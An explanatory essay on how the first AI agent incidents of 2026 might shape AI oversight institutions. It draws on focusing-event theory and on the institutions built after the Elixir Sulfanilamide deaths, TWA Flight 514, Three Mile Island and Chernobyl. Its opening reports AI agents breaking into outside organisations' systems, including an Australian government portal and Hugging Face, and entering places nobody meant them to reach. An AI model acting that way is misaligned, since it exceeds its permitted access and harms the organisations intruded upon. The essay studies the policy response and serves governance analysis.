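# How first major AI agent incidents could shape the institutions that govern AI

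## What a focusing event is, and how to judge what follows it

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, including an Australian government portal and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Governments and AI companies have begun to respond. It is not yet clear whether the incidents will lead to a lasting oversight body, an overreaction, or very little once attention fades. Most of the evidence on this question comes from older disasters in other fields.

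An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, with little or no human direction of each step. A chatbot asked how to repair a program gives an answer, but an agent given the job may, within an hour, read the files, rewrite several of them, run the tests and install other software. An AI agent incident is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm or reach systems that nobody meant them to reach. This includes events that do no damage, such as an agent entering a stranger's database and changing nothing, because the agent could have changed something. People who debate AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an event that shows a larger future danger without being a catastrophe itself.

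Political scientists have spent some forty years studying how sudden events turn into laws and agencies, or fail to.

### Streams, windows and entrepreneurs

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book about how some issues reach the agenda of the US Congress while others never do. The agenda here means the short list of subjects that officials are paying attention to. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his framework as three streams of activity. The problem stream contains the troubles that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals, some of which specialists drafted years before anyone in power wanted them. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what organised interests want and how elected officials read the national mood. Each stream develops mostly independently of the others.

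A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that large change is possible. A person or group, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, still has to bring the three together by keeping a proposal ready and pushing it when the window opens. The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019) writes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that the best strategy for opponents of change is to slow the process until the public is no longer alarmed and has begun to consider the drawbacks.

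Kingdon thought that most problems need a push before officials notice them, either from a statistic, such as a jump in unemployment, or from a focusing event. He used that term loosely to cover disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on (his example was the CAT scanner as a symbol of expensive medicine) and policymakers' own experiences. Birkland limited the term to disasters. Symbols and personal experiences have no definite time and place, so researchers cannot easily compare what came before them with what came after.

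### Birkland's definition and the path to reform

Birkland developed the narrower definition in *After Disaster* (1997), and DeLeo and colleagues call it the standard one among scholars of disaster policy. Under this definition, a potential focusing event has five properties.

- It is sudden. Groups that would rather keep an issue quiet have no time to prepare, and officials can present the event as bad luck, which makes it easier for them to act without admitting fault.
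- It is relatively rare. In a field where such things happen often, one more adds little that the specialists did not already know.
- People can reasonably call it harmful, or say that it reveals possible future harm.
- The harm, actual or possible, falls on a definable place or on a "community of interest", meaning people with a shared stake wherever they live. Air crashes get more attention than car crashes for this reason, although flying is safer: the deaths come all at once and in one spot.
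- Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

An AI agent incident can easily have the first four properties, but the fifth is less certain. Bystanders can't see an intrusion into a computer system, so when the public learns of it depends on who knows and when they choose to speak.

In Birkland's account, an event leads to reform through attention, group mobilisation and learning. Attention comes first and is mostly negative, which weakens the control of the small group of officials and companies that normally runs the field undisturbed. Groups then mobilise. Some present the event as proof that existing policy failed and propose their own remedy, while others try to keep the dispute small. Officials who look into what went wrong may learn about their tools (the inspections were too rare) or about the problem itself (more inspections would never have helped). Policy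 change comes last, and it can happen without learning. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law is not evidence of learning, since many laws passed after disasters do little more than send extra money to existing programmes.

By 2019 Birkland thought his early account was too mechanical. He had assumed that more attention would make the causes of an event clearer, but often it does not. He and Regina Lawrence found that after the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and underfunded school programmes. Congress then approved harsher penalties and money for school security, both of which were within its power. It has no easy way to regulate entertainment, and it does not run schools. So the content of a reform may depend as much on the powers lawmakers already have as on what caused the disaster.

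### Why earthquakes changed policy and hurricanes mostly did not

*After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. For each event, Birkland recorded its size, measured by deaths and the value of damaged property, and its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect. He then measured how much the agenda grew around the event, looking for effects over the following two years. His model of attention also included media coverage, the number of voices that joined the discussion, and its tone, meaning attitudes toward existing policy. Separately, he examined who testified before congressional committees and what they talked about.

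The clearest contrast is between earthquakes and hurricanes, which Birkland (2005) compared in a lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*. California passed the Field Act, which required safer school buildings, in the same year as the 1933 Long Beach earthquake. After the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, the state passed laws on building near faults (1972), hospital safety (1973) and a permanent Seismic Safety Commission (1975). A national earthquake act followed in 1977. Birkland could find only one hurricane with as much influence on state policy, Andrew in 1992. The federal programme on wind hazards, which was copied from the earthquake programme, dates only from 2004, 27 years after the earthquake act.

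Witnesses before Congress differed in the same way. Witnesses on earthquakes talked about disaster relief when discussing a particular earthquake, and otherwise about the national programme to reduce damage from future ones. Witnesses on hurricanes talked about relief in both situations, because they had little else to discuss.

Birkland's explanation starts with the experts. Seismologists had a professional society from 1906, and together with structural engineers they pressed for a national programme over decades. Hurricanes had only a small professional community behind them. Earthquakes also cause more dread because nobody can predict them, whereas hurricanes are forecast and coastal residents get used to boarding up and leaving. Large earthquakes kept striking one state, which got better at applying the lessons, while hurricane damage was scattered. Engineers can make buildings safer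 against shaking, but protection from hurricanes often means restricting where people may build. Because all these differences favoured earthquake reform, the comparison cannot show which mattered most. It does count against the idea that the deadliest or costliest events produce the most reform.

*Defocusing disasters?*, a recent theoretical paper by Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, suggests that a more extreme climate disaster can even make preventive policy less likely. In its model, a disaster makes people more willing to pay for prevention, but it also destroys output and forces the government to spend on rebuilding. Under some conditions, the second effect outweighs the first. Break-ins by AI agents have not depleted any government's budget, so the mechanism does not apply directly, but the model is still a reason to treat the scale of harm as one feature among several.

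The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did no visible damage, which allowed supporters and opponents of nuclear power to interpret it differently. A reactor lost coolant and part of its fuel melted, but by all accounts no one was killed. Nuclear companies were much more willing to appear before Congress afterwards than oil companies were after a big spill, because they could argue that the plant's several layers of protection had worked. Their opponents saw a near-disaster in the same facts, and the two sides were already so far apart that the accident changed few minds. Birkland, following the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, dates the collapse of the old pro-nuclear alliance in Washington to 1974, five years before the accident that many people believe ended the growth of American nuclear power. An AI agent incident that does no visible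 damage could be interpreted in the same two ways, and the company involved would have the same reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation.

### The Exxon Valdez, step by step

The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989. The event had every property on Birkland's list. It was sudden, spills of that size were rare, and the harm was plain and fell on one stretch of coast. The public and Congress saw it at the same time on television. Birkland doubts that the same spill would have mattered as much twenty years earlier, when broadcasters could not have sent live pictures from Alaska.

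The attention came from pictures of oiled birds and sea mammals in what viewers took to be untouched wilderness. In an industrial harbour, the same oil might have been seen as more damage to an already damaged place.

The groups then mobilised in opposite directions. Environmental organisations testified before congressional committees more often than they had before the spill, and they were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they discussed oil spills as a general problem and avoided linking it to the Exxon Valdez. People outside the hearings argued over the cause of the spill, with explanations including a drunken captain, an act of God and government interference.

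Legislation on oil spill cleanup had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years when the tanker hit the reef, so a proposal was ready. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, about seventeen months after the spill, and DeLeo and colleagues credit it with substantial changes to prevention and response.

Learning is the hardest step to identify in this case. Much of the argument over oil spill law predated the accident. The act probably reflects both lessons from Alaska and a sudden willingness to settle an old dispute, but it is difficult to say how much of each. Still, the fourteen years of failure seem less wasted in hindsight, because Congress did not have to start from nothing while the public was watching.

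### How attention fades

Forgetting, in the sense that matters for institutions, is the loss of public and official attention before any lasting change has come about. The standard account of it is the issue-attention cycle, which Anthony Downs described in a 1972 article about the environment. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists its five stages:

1. the pre-problem state, in which mostly experts and advocates know about the trouble;
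2. alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm;
3. a growing sense of what significant progress would cost;
4. a gradual decline of public interest;
5. the post-problem state, which Downs, in a passage that Cahn quotes, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention".

People's enthusiasm cools in the third stage because they find out that the remedy is expensive or would hurt someone they sympathise with, not simply because they get bored.

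The 1985 paper also tested the cycle against the record of US federal organisations. Organisational activity peaked at the same time as public concern or immediately afterwards, which suggests that a new body usually has to get started early. Downs's cycle leaves out the fact that an organisation officials set up in the second stage may still exist in the fifth, with staff whose job is to keep paying attention to the problem after the public has lost interest.

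Public attention to disasters may also be weaker than it was. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) tracked Google searches over a one-year period for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Public interest was significantly lower during the pandemic and remained lower afterwards. The proposed explanation is that a flood of information and misinformation, together with political polarisation, has dulled the effect of events and the stories people tell about them. That explanation is more conjectural than the measured fall in searches, because six storms in each period is a small sample, storms differ in strength and in where they land, and search traffic is only one sign of what people care about.

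If numbing is real, it complicates an older finding by DeLeo and colleagues that single events tend not to open policy windows. They report that windows open as experience of the same problem builds up. Kingdon likewise thought that one accident can look like a fluke, while two close together look like a trend. In a run of AI agent incidents in a single summer, each new incident might strengthen the case for action or make people less concerned, and it is not obvious which effect is stronger.

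### What survives after a law passes

A law passed after a focusing event may still not last. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik followed American reforms in taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government procurement to see which ones lasted. He concluded that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of interests and change the surrounding politics. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) notes that the book is about an especially difficult kind of reform, made for the general public without powerful groups behind it.

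In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik said that a policy lasts when it creates supporters who would lose something by its repeal, and when companies have invested on the assumption that it will continue. It is at risk when its benefits are spread thinly over everyone and its costs fall heavily on a few. Rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, fit the second description fairly well. They might still become more durable if those companies hired compliance staff, or if an auditing industry grew up around the rules and lobbied to keep them.

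Patashnik also cites figures from Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. In each of its first ten years, a US federal programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing substantially, and about a 1 percent chance of outright termination. Programmes that survive the first decade are much more likely to continue unchanged. Research on laws has found a similar pattern, with the risk of repeal rising for about a decade after the president signs them. Laws that only one party supported are also more likely to be repealed.

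Agencies are not immortal either, although political scientists used to say they were. An early count by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had disappeared between 1923 and the 1970s. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman's sample missed many short-lived agencies because it left out those that appeared after 1923 and vanished before 1973. Lewis therefore counted every agency in the federal government's manual that began between 1946 and 1997, except purely advisory bodies. Of these 426 agencies, the government had closed or remade 251 by the end of 1997.

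Lewis calls these agencies "terminated", but the word is too strong for some of them, because he also counted agencies that had changed name, location and function while their staff kept working elsewhere. The share terminated by his definition is 59 percent, although the article prints 62.

Lewis then estimated the hazard rate, which is the probability that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The rate is about 67 percent higher when the president is from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. It is about twice as high when one party controls both the White House and Congress as when control is divided. An agency that began under one party's full control and later comes under the other's is about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years, and 25 percent less likely to survive thirty. Agencies that Congress created by statute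 were about half as likely to end as those that rested on executive action, so an oversight body created only by executive order is less likely to last.

An agency's work often continues after the agency closes. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. In the same year, Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technology since 1972.

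These findings suggest calling an institution durable if it still has its mandate, staff and money, and is still used, ten years after the event, or after a change of government if it is younger. Ten years covers the period in which programmes and laws are most at risk, and a change of government is the danger that Lewis measured. The test includes use because a body can keep its office and budget long after people stop bringing it work. No body that governments or companies created in response to the incidents of 2026 can pass the ten-year test before 2036.

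A response can last and still be an overreaction, meaning that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits or that it does not address the cause of the event. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland makes this kind of criticism of the reorganisation of US emergency management after September 11, which he thinks the attacks did little to justify.

### Is the idea circular?

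A sceptic can say that all of this is hindsight, because researchers call an event "focusing" once it has changed policy and then explain the change by saying that the event was focusing. The term would explain nothing if researchers used it only in this way.

Birkland addresses this problem by calling such events "potential" focusing events. The five properties describe the event itself, so anyone can check them within days. Whether the event becomes focal can only be judged from the record of the following years. The properties and the effects don't always occur together. Most hurricanes have the five properties but have led to little change. The COVID-19 pandemic had an enormous effect on the agendas of Congress and the press, yet DeLeo and colleagues concluded that it was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place and experts had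 expected something like it.

That deals with the circularity, but it also means the theory can't predict how focal an event will be. Birkland calls it "retrodictive" because it can only explain this afterward. He does think that someone who knows the event and the policy community around it can make a tentative forecast. For the incidents of 2026, that means comparing them with earlier cases, including ones that led to little, since a list of only the disasters that led to famous agencies would make it look as if every disaster leads to one. The cases can be compared on seven features.

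- The harm and its victims: how much damage there was, who suffered it, and whether other people could see it.
- The clarity of the cause: whether investigators and the public settled on one explanation or went on arguing over several.
- Who disclosed the event: the organisation responsible, the victim, an official or a journalist, and how long after the fact.
- Whether a proposal was ready, and who had been holding it.
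- The time to the first institution, counted to the point at which a body existed and not to the first promise of one.
- Its powers and funding: whether it could compel anyone to do anything, who paid for it, and whether it rested on a statute, an executive order or a voluntary agreement.
- Its state in 2026: whether it still has a mandate, staff, money and use, and if it has gone, who does its work now.

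## 1937 to 1989: institutions built after poisonings, air crashes and reactor accidents

Four disasters in medicine, aviation and nuclear power between 1937 and 1986 led to institutions that still operate. One led to a regulator that can keep a product off the market, another to a system that collects confidential reports and cannot punish anyone, and a third to a private inspectorate that nuclear companies set up for themselves. The last led to two treaties and a worldwide association of plant operators. Because all four produced something that lasted, they are most useful as evidence of what people had prepared beforehand and why the results survived.

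### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

Before 1938, a company could sell a new drug in the United States without anyone's approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforced a 1906 law that mostly covered adulterated goods and false statements about ingredients. After Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, the agency pressed for a replacement. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of its official history, lists what it wanted: quality standards for food, a ban on false therapeutic claims, authority over cosmetics and medical devices, a clear right to inspect factories, and control of advertising. To show what the old law allowed, FDA staff exhibited legal products in a display that a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". It included a worthless "cure" for diabetes, a radium tonic that slowly killed the people who drank it, and an eyelash dye that had blinded at least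 one woman.

The bill nevertheless spent five years in Congress. The book *Food and Drug Legislation in the New Deal* describes those years as a long battle between interest groups. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's magazine, says the two sides had settled most of their disagreements by 1937, but Congress still was not acting.

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity,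 and no law required such a test. Massengill sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September.

Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, noticed the deaths. Their reports reached the American Medical Association on 11 October. Its laboratory identified the poison, and its officers issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard three days later, from a doctor in New York. By then Massengill knew, and had sent telegrams asking more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, without mentioning that it could kill. The company sent a second message with the words "may be dangerous to life" only when the FDA insisted.

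Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for bottles, with help from state and local officials. In one establishment they checked 20,000 sales slips. In South Carolina, an inspector followed local gossip to the grave of a mill worker, where the family had left the medicine, as was customary. The search recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made. The rest killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

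The inspectors could seize the drug only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none, so the FDA could charge the company with misbranding. If the label had read "solution", Ballentine points out, the agency would have had no authority to recover any of it. Massengill's owner denied any responsibility and said there had been no error in the manufacture. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, was a clear example of a policy entrepreneur, since he was already campaigning for the pending bill when the deaths occurred. He told the public that his agency had been forced to act on a "technical and trivial charge", and that such deaths would continue until Congress required medicines to be safe.

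Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports from Tulsa. The deaths had helped the bill pass and had also changed it. Its most important provision required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency's history does not list this requirement among the aims of the original campaign, and Ballentine describes the section on new drugs as an addition meant to prevent another such disaster. A separate law gave authority over drug advertisements, which had nothing to do with the deaths, to the Federal Trade Commission rather than the FDA.

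Some scholars tell the history of regulation as a series of tragedies, each of which outrages the public until officials act. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), which examines the 1938 act, notes that this account has become a rival to the theory that regulation mainly serves the industries it covers. The elixir's role in the safety provision fits the tragedy account well, but the rest of the act fits less well because it came from years of drafting and bargaining over the bill. Without that bill, Congress might still have passed a law in 1938, but probably a narrow one about solvents or drug testing.

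Congress also didn't have to found an agency. It gave a new job to an existing one that already had inspectors in the field. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, a medical history of the case, describes how the agency changed from a policing body that confiscated bad drugs into a regulator that oversees the evaluation of new ones. That change has lasted 88 years, through many governments. Ballentine credits it with saving the United States, a generation later, from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Germany and Britain. The thalidomide disaster pushed another pending bill through Congress in 1962.

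The power to refuse a drug also does harm, which is harder to count because the patients who would have benefited from a delayed medicine do not know who they are. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, stresses how FDA officials used opportunities to widen their influence over companies and doctors. But the 1938 provision itself is hard to call an overreaction. A few simple animal experiments would have revealed the poison, and the act made companies do that kind of testing.

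### TWA Flight 514 and a reporting system nobody has to fear

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud and turbulence. The crew descended to 1,800 feet too early and flew into Mount Weather, Virginia, about 46 kilometres west of the airport, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, found that the crash happened mainly because the approach chart showed the altitude limits badly and the crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control.

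They also discovered that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. United had recently started a programme that let its pilots report safety problems anonymously, and this crew had used it. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) reports that United warned its own pilots and that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was also notified. But nobody had the job of passing the warning on to other airlines, so it did not help the TWA crew.

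A plan for sharing such information already existed. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces it to a group of senior pilots whom the transportation secretary, Claude Brinegar, had asked to study air safety in the early 1970s. They recommended an incident reporting programme and concluded that it would need to offer anonymity, and possibly immunity from punishment. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center were studying human error in flight at the same time. According to the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the researchers had begun work on their own voluntary system, modelled on a military one.

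The FAA opened a reporting programme in April 1975, less than five months after the crash, and it failed. Most aviation organisations opposed it because they believed the FAA had manipulated or omitted data that pilots supplied for an earlier study of near collisions. Reporting a mistake to the FAA also meant admitting it to the agency that could fine pilots and suspend their licences.

NASA had no such power and was willing to act as what both agencies called an "honest broker". Under an agreement of August 1975, the FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and grants the immunity, while NASA receives and analyses the reports. The system began work on 15 April 1976, sixteen and a half months after the crash. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, an early summary of its results, records that NASA received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins in the first quarter.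 The organisations that had shunned the FAA's version told their members to take part after winning some changes, such as the removal of airlines' names from the database.

Anyone in aviation can file a report by filling in a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. NASA first checks for reports of crimes and accidents, which it sends to the authorities with the name attached. It keeps the other reports. An analyst may telephone the reporter to ask what happened. NASA then returns the strip as a receipt, keeps no copy, and removes any other detail that could identify the people involved. If the report describes a hazard that someone can fix, NASA alerts the body responsible. Early alerts led one major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in the rain, and other alerts led to corrections on outdated charts.

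The receipt is also the reporter's protection. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not use the reports in enforcement, apart from information on crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation from some other source, it may record the violation but will not impose a fine or a suspension, provided that four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
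- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that the person is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they reported the event to NASA within ten days of it, or of the day on which they should have known about it.

The immunity was wider at first, when one report protected everyone involved in an incident. In March 1979, the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the immunity, and he had serious arguments. The FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but the immunity had prevented another 116. At least one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Bond also said the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports.

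Pilots, air traffic controllers and business aircraft owners objected, and a congressional subcommittee called Bond to a hearing. Its chairman, John Burton, found that about 28 percent of the lost cases had instead failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. The two sides compromised that summer. Immunity now covers only the person who files the report, and the FAA can complete its investigation. In exchange, the ban on using the reports for punishment became part of the federal aviation regulations.

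ASRS rests on an agreement between two agencies and has no law of its own. Lewis's figures suggest that bodies based on executive action are more likely to end, but the quarrel of 1979 shows why ASRS survived. Its users had an advisory committee and strong unions, each user stood to lose something valuable, and they fought to keep it within weeks. This closely fits Patashnik's point about reforms that create their own defenders.

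The number of reports has also kept growing. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) reports a rise from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, and AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports, over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts.

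Those figures show that people use the system, which is part of the test of durability, but they do not measure safety. Reports can increase because flying has become more dangerous or because people are more willing to report. NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* says that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. ASRS cannot order repairs, and nobody can count the crashes it has prevented. Still, it directly addresses the failure that the crash exposed. The same paper says that a company with an internal reporting scheme may be tempted to suppress findings that would embarrass it or help a competitor, which is one reason to have a national system even when every company has its own.

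### Three Mile Island: a public regulator and a private one

The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 frightened many people. Officials gave conflicting accounts of it, and about 140,000 residents left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-person commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission (1979) delivered its report on 30 October, seven months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Equipment had failed, but the commission put most of the blame on "people-related problems" (Physics Today, *Study Blames "People-Related Problems" for TMI Accident*). The plant's operators had received the training that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required, but the investigators thought those requirements "shallow", as Time's *Energy: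 Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reported. The NRC proposed to fine the plant's owner $155,000, the legal maximum.

The Kemeny Commission's *Overall Conclusion* called for fundamental changes in the organisation, procedures and, above all, the attitudes of the NRC. The commissioners wanted a new agency to replace the NRC. That did not happen, but the NRC reformed its rules on operator training, emergency planning and human factors engineering (designing controls to suit the way people behave under stress).

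The commissioners also thought that obeying regulations would never be enough. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* said the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". Soon after the accident, a committee of nuclear companies had already proposed an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to a speaker in a National Academies volume. The commission's report describes INPO as "recently created", though its formal start is usually given as December 1979, nine months after the accident. No law or executive order required it, and the nuclear companies pay for it.

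#### How INPO gets companies to listen

INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants spends two weeks at a site, watching the work and reviewing operating data. The team then reports on the plant's strengths and weaknesses, and the plant's managers reply in writing with what they will do about the weaknesses, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit by Congress's investigative office, found that INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months. INPO's standards are higher than the legal minimum, and it lets each company choose how to meet them.

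INPO has no legal authority to punish anyone, so it relies on embarrassment. It brings the companies' chief executives together every year for a meeting that is partly private. An executive at the power company NRG Energy, quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), said that the chief executives "are really challenged by their peers" about their decisions and results. If a company still does not respond, INPO can go to its board of directors. According to a 2011 presentation at the Washington think tank CSIS, INPO's pressure can lead to a plant shutdown or a change of leadership. The presentation also mentions that some members resisted INPO during its first five years, and that a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

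Insurance gives plants a financial reason to cooperate, because a plant's INPO rating affects its premium. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He attributes the industry's change in attitude to the Price-Anderson Act, the federal nuclear liability law, which makes the owners of all reactors share the bill for a very large accident at any one of them. In effect, each company insures its competitors, so it has good reason to care how they run their plants. But the act predates the accident, so it cannot by itself explain why the companies set up INPO in 1979. Devanney says they had not taken the danger seriously until then.

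The political scientist Joseph Rees made the best-known argument about INPO in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. He held that after Three Mile Island, each company understood that another serious accident at any plant could end public tolerance of nuclear power and ruin them all. The worst operator therefore held the best ones hostage, and they were willing to pressure it. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains the industry's commitment to INPO in much the same way, and an executive told Claims Journal that "we sink or swim together".

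The argument depends on some features of the nuclear industry. A few companies ran similar reactors, and most sold electricity to customers who had no other supplier, so they lost little by telling a neighbour how to run a reactor better. The public also made no distinction between them, so an accident at one company hurt the others. Frontier AI developers are few as well, but they compete hard for the same customers, and a company might hope to gain from a rival's accident. INPO also had the backing of a regulator with inspectors at every plant and the power to stop operations. Closed meetings of executives would probably not have achieved as much without that regulator.

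#### Secrecy and cost

INPO's evaluations are confidential, which probably helps companies speak more openly but prevents outsiders from checking whether the evaluations are as good as the industry believes. The GAO audit examined whether this confidentiality had also limited what the government published. When the NRC learned of a problem that might affect several plants, it normally issued a public notice, about 90 of them a year. In about twelve cases over two years, it issued no notice because INPO had already told the companies. One case concerned pressure relief valves with badly set nozzles, which three plants had reported over five years. The industry knew about the valves, but the public did not learn that the problem might be widespread. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already told the companies.

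The auditors found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, of which it carried out about 6,000 a year, though in 1982 it had cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO that followed a two-year investigation, was much harsher. It accused the NRC of letting serious safety problems go unresolved for nearly twenty years after the accident, in deference to the industry.

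Other critics make the opposite complaint, that the reforms made nuclear power too expensive. An essay on the blog theoptionspace, which compares past disasters for readers interested in AI policy, says the reforms improved safety but also raised costs. It adds that many planned reactors were cancelled between 1980 and 1984, and that the NRC approved no new ones until 2012. How much of this was due to the Three Mile Island accident is disputed, since Birkland dates the collapse of political support for nuclear power to five years before it. The new rules on training and control rooms did address the problems the Kemeny Commission had found. Whether they were worth their cost depends on what accidents would have happened without them.

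INPO has lasted several times longer than the ten-year test requires, and it still evaluates American plants. After BP's oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, nuclear executives recommended INPO as a model for oil drilling.

### Chernobyl, two treaties and a world association

Three Mile Island produced no treaty. The radiation stayed near the plant, and the accident exposed failures that the United States could fix at home. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, reviewed its safety guides, which remained voluntary. In 1982 it began sending teams to inspect plants when governments invited them.

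The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The authorities first moved about 116,000 people out of the area, and another 210,000 resettled after 1990. The Soviet government tried to conceal the accident. The outside world found out because workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation on 28 April. When Sweden pressed for an explanation, Moscow admitted the accident but insisted it was under control. Soviet officials gave a full account only on 25 August, at a meeting with the IAEA.

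Governments adopted two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. A government that joins the notification convention must warn other countries about an accident that could send radioactive material over its borders. The Soviet Union had no such obligation when Chernobyl exploded, and it did not promptly warn other countries. The conventions addressed this most obvious failure but required little of governments. Countries promised to tell each other about accidents and to help, but they did not accept any outside control over how they built and ran their reactors.

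#### What the IAEA contributed

Theoptionspace argues that the conventions would have taken years without the IAEA, and the case for this is good. Western governments would have had little trust in a conference organised by the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union had reasons to stay away from one organised by the West. But the Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA and was used to working there. The agency also employed nuclear engineers and lawyers who knew how to draft treaties, and it had an expert group that both sides respected. Its director general, Hans Blix, could put them all to work at once.

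The alternatives to the IAEA were worse. In the UN Security Council, any permanent member could have vetoed a text, and the General Assembly had no nuclear experts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development did not include the Soviet Union. Even the treaty banning landmines, which its supporters negotiated through an unusually fast process, took 14 months. Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, also credits the IAEA with providing a place to negotiate, but adds that Cold War tensions had blocked binding agreements of this kind before the disaster. So the agency had been available for years without producing them, and the fallout gave governments a reason to use it.

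The conventions are still in use. Representatives of the member countries held their eleventh meeting in Vienna in June 2022. The conventions have no inspectors of their own and depend on the IAEA for staff and meetings. This may have helped them last, since there was no separate budget to cut.

The companies and state enterprises that ran the world's reactors took longer. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which is voluntary, like INPO, and copied its methods: visits by teams from other plants, shared performance data, common standards and regular conferences. INPO had been running for almost ten years and could show the founders how the work was done. The 1979 accident had led to no international agreement, but the organisation created in response to it became the model for one of the main international bodies of the 1980s.

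#### Why Fukushima led to less

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear events, the same as Chernobyl. Governments responded through the IAEA with a non-binding Action Plan on nuclear safety.

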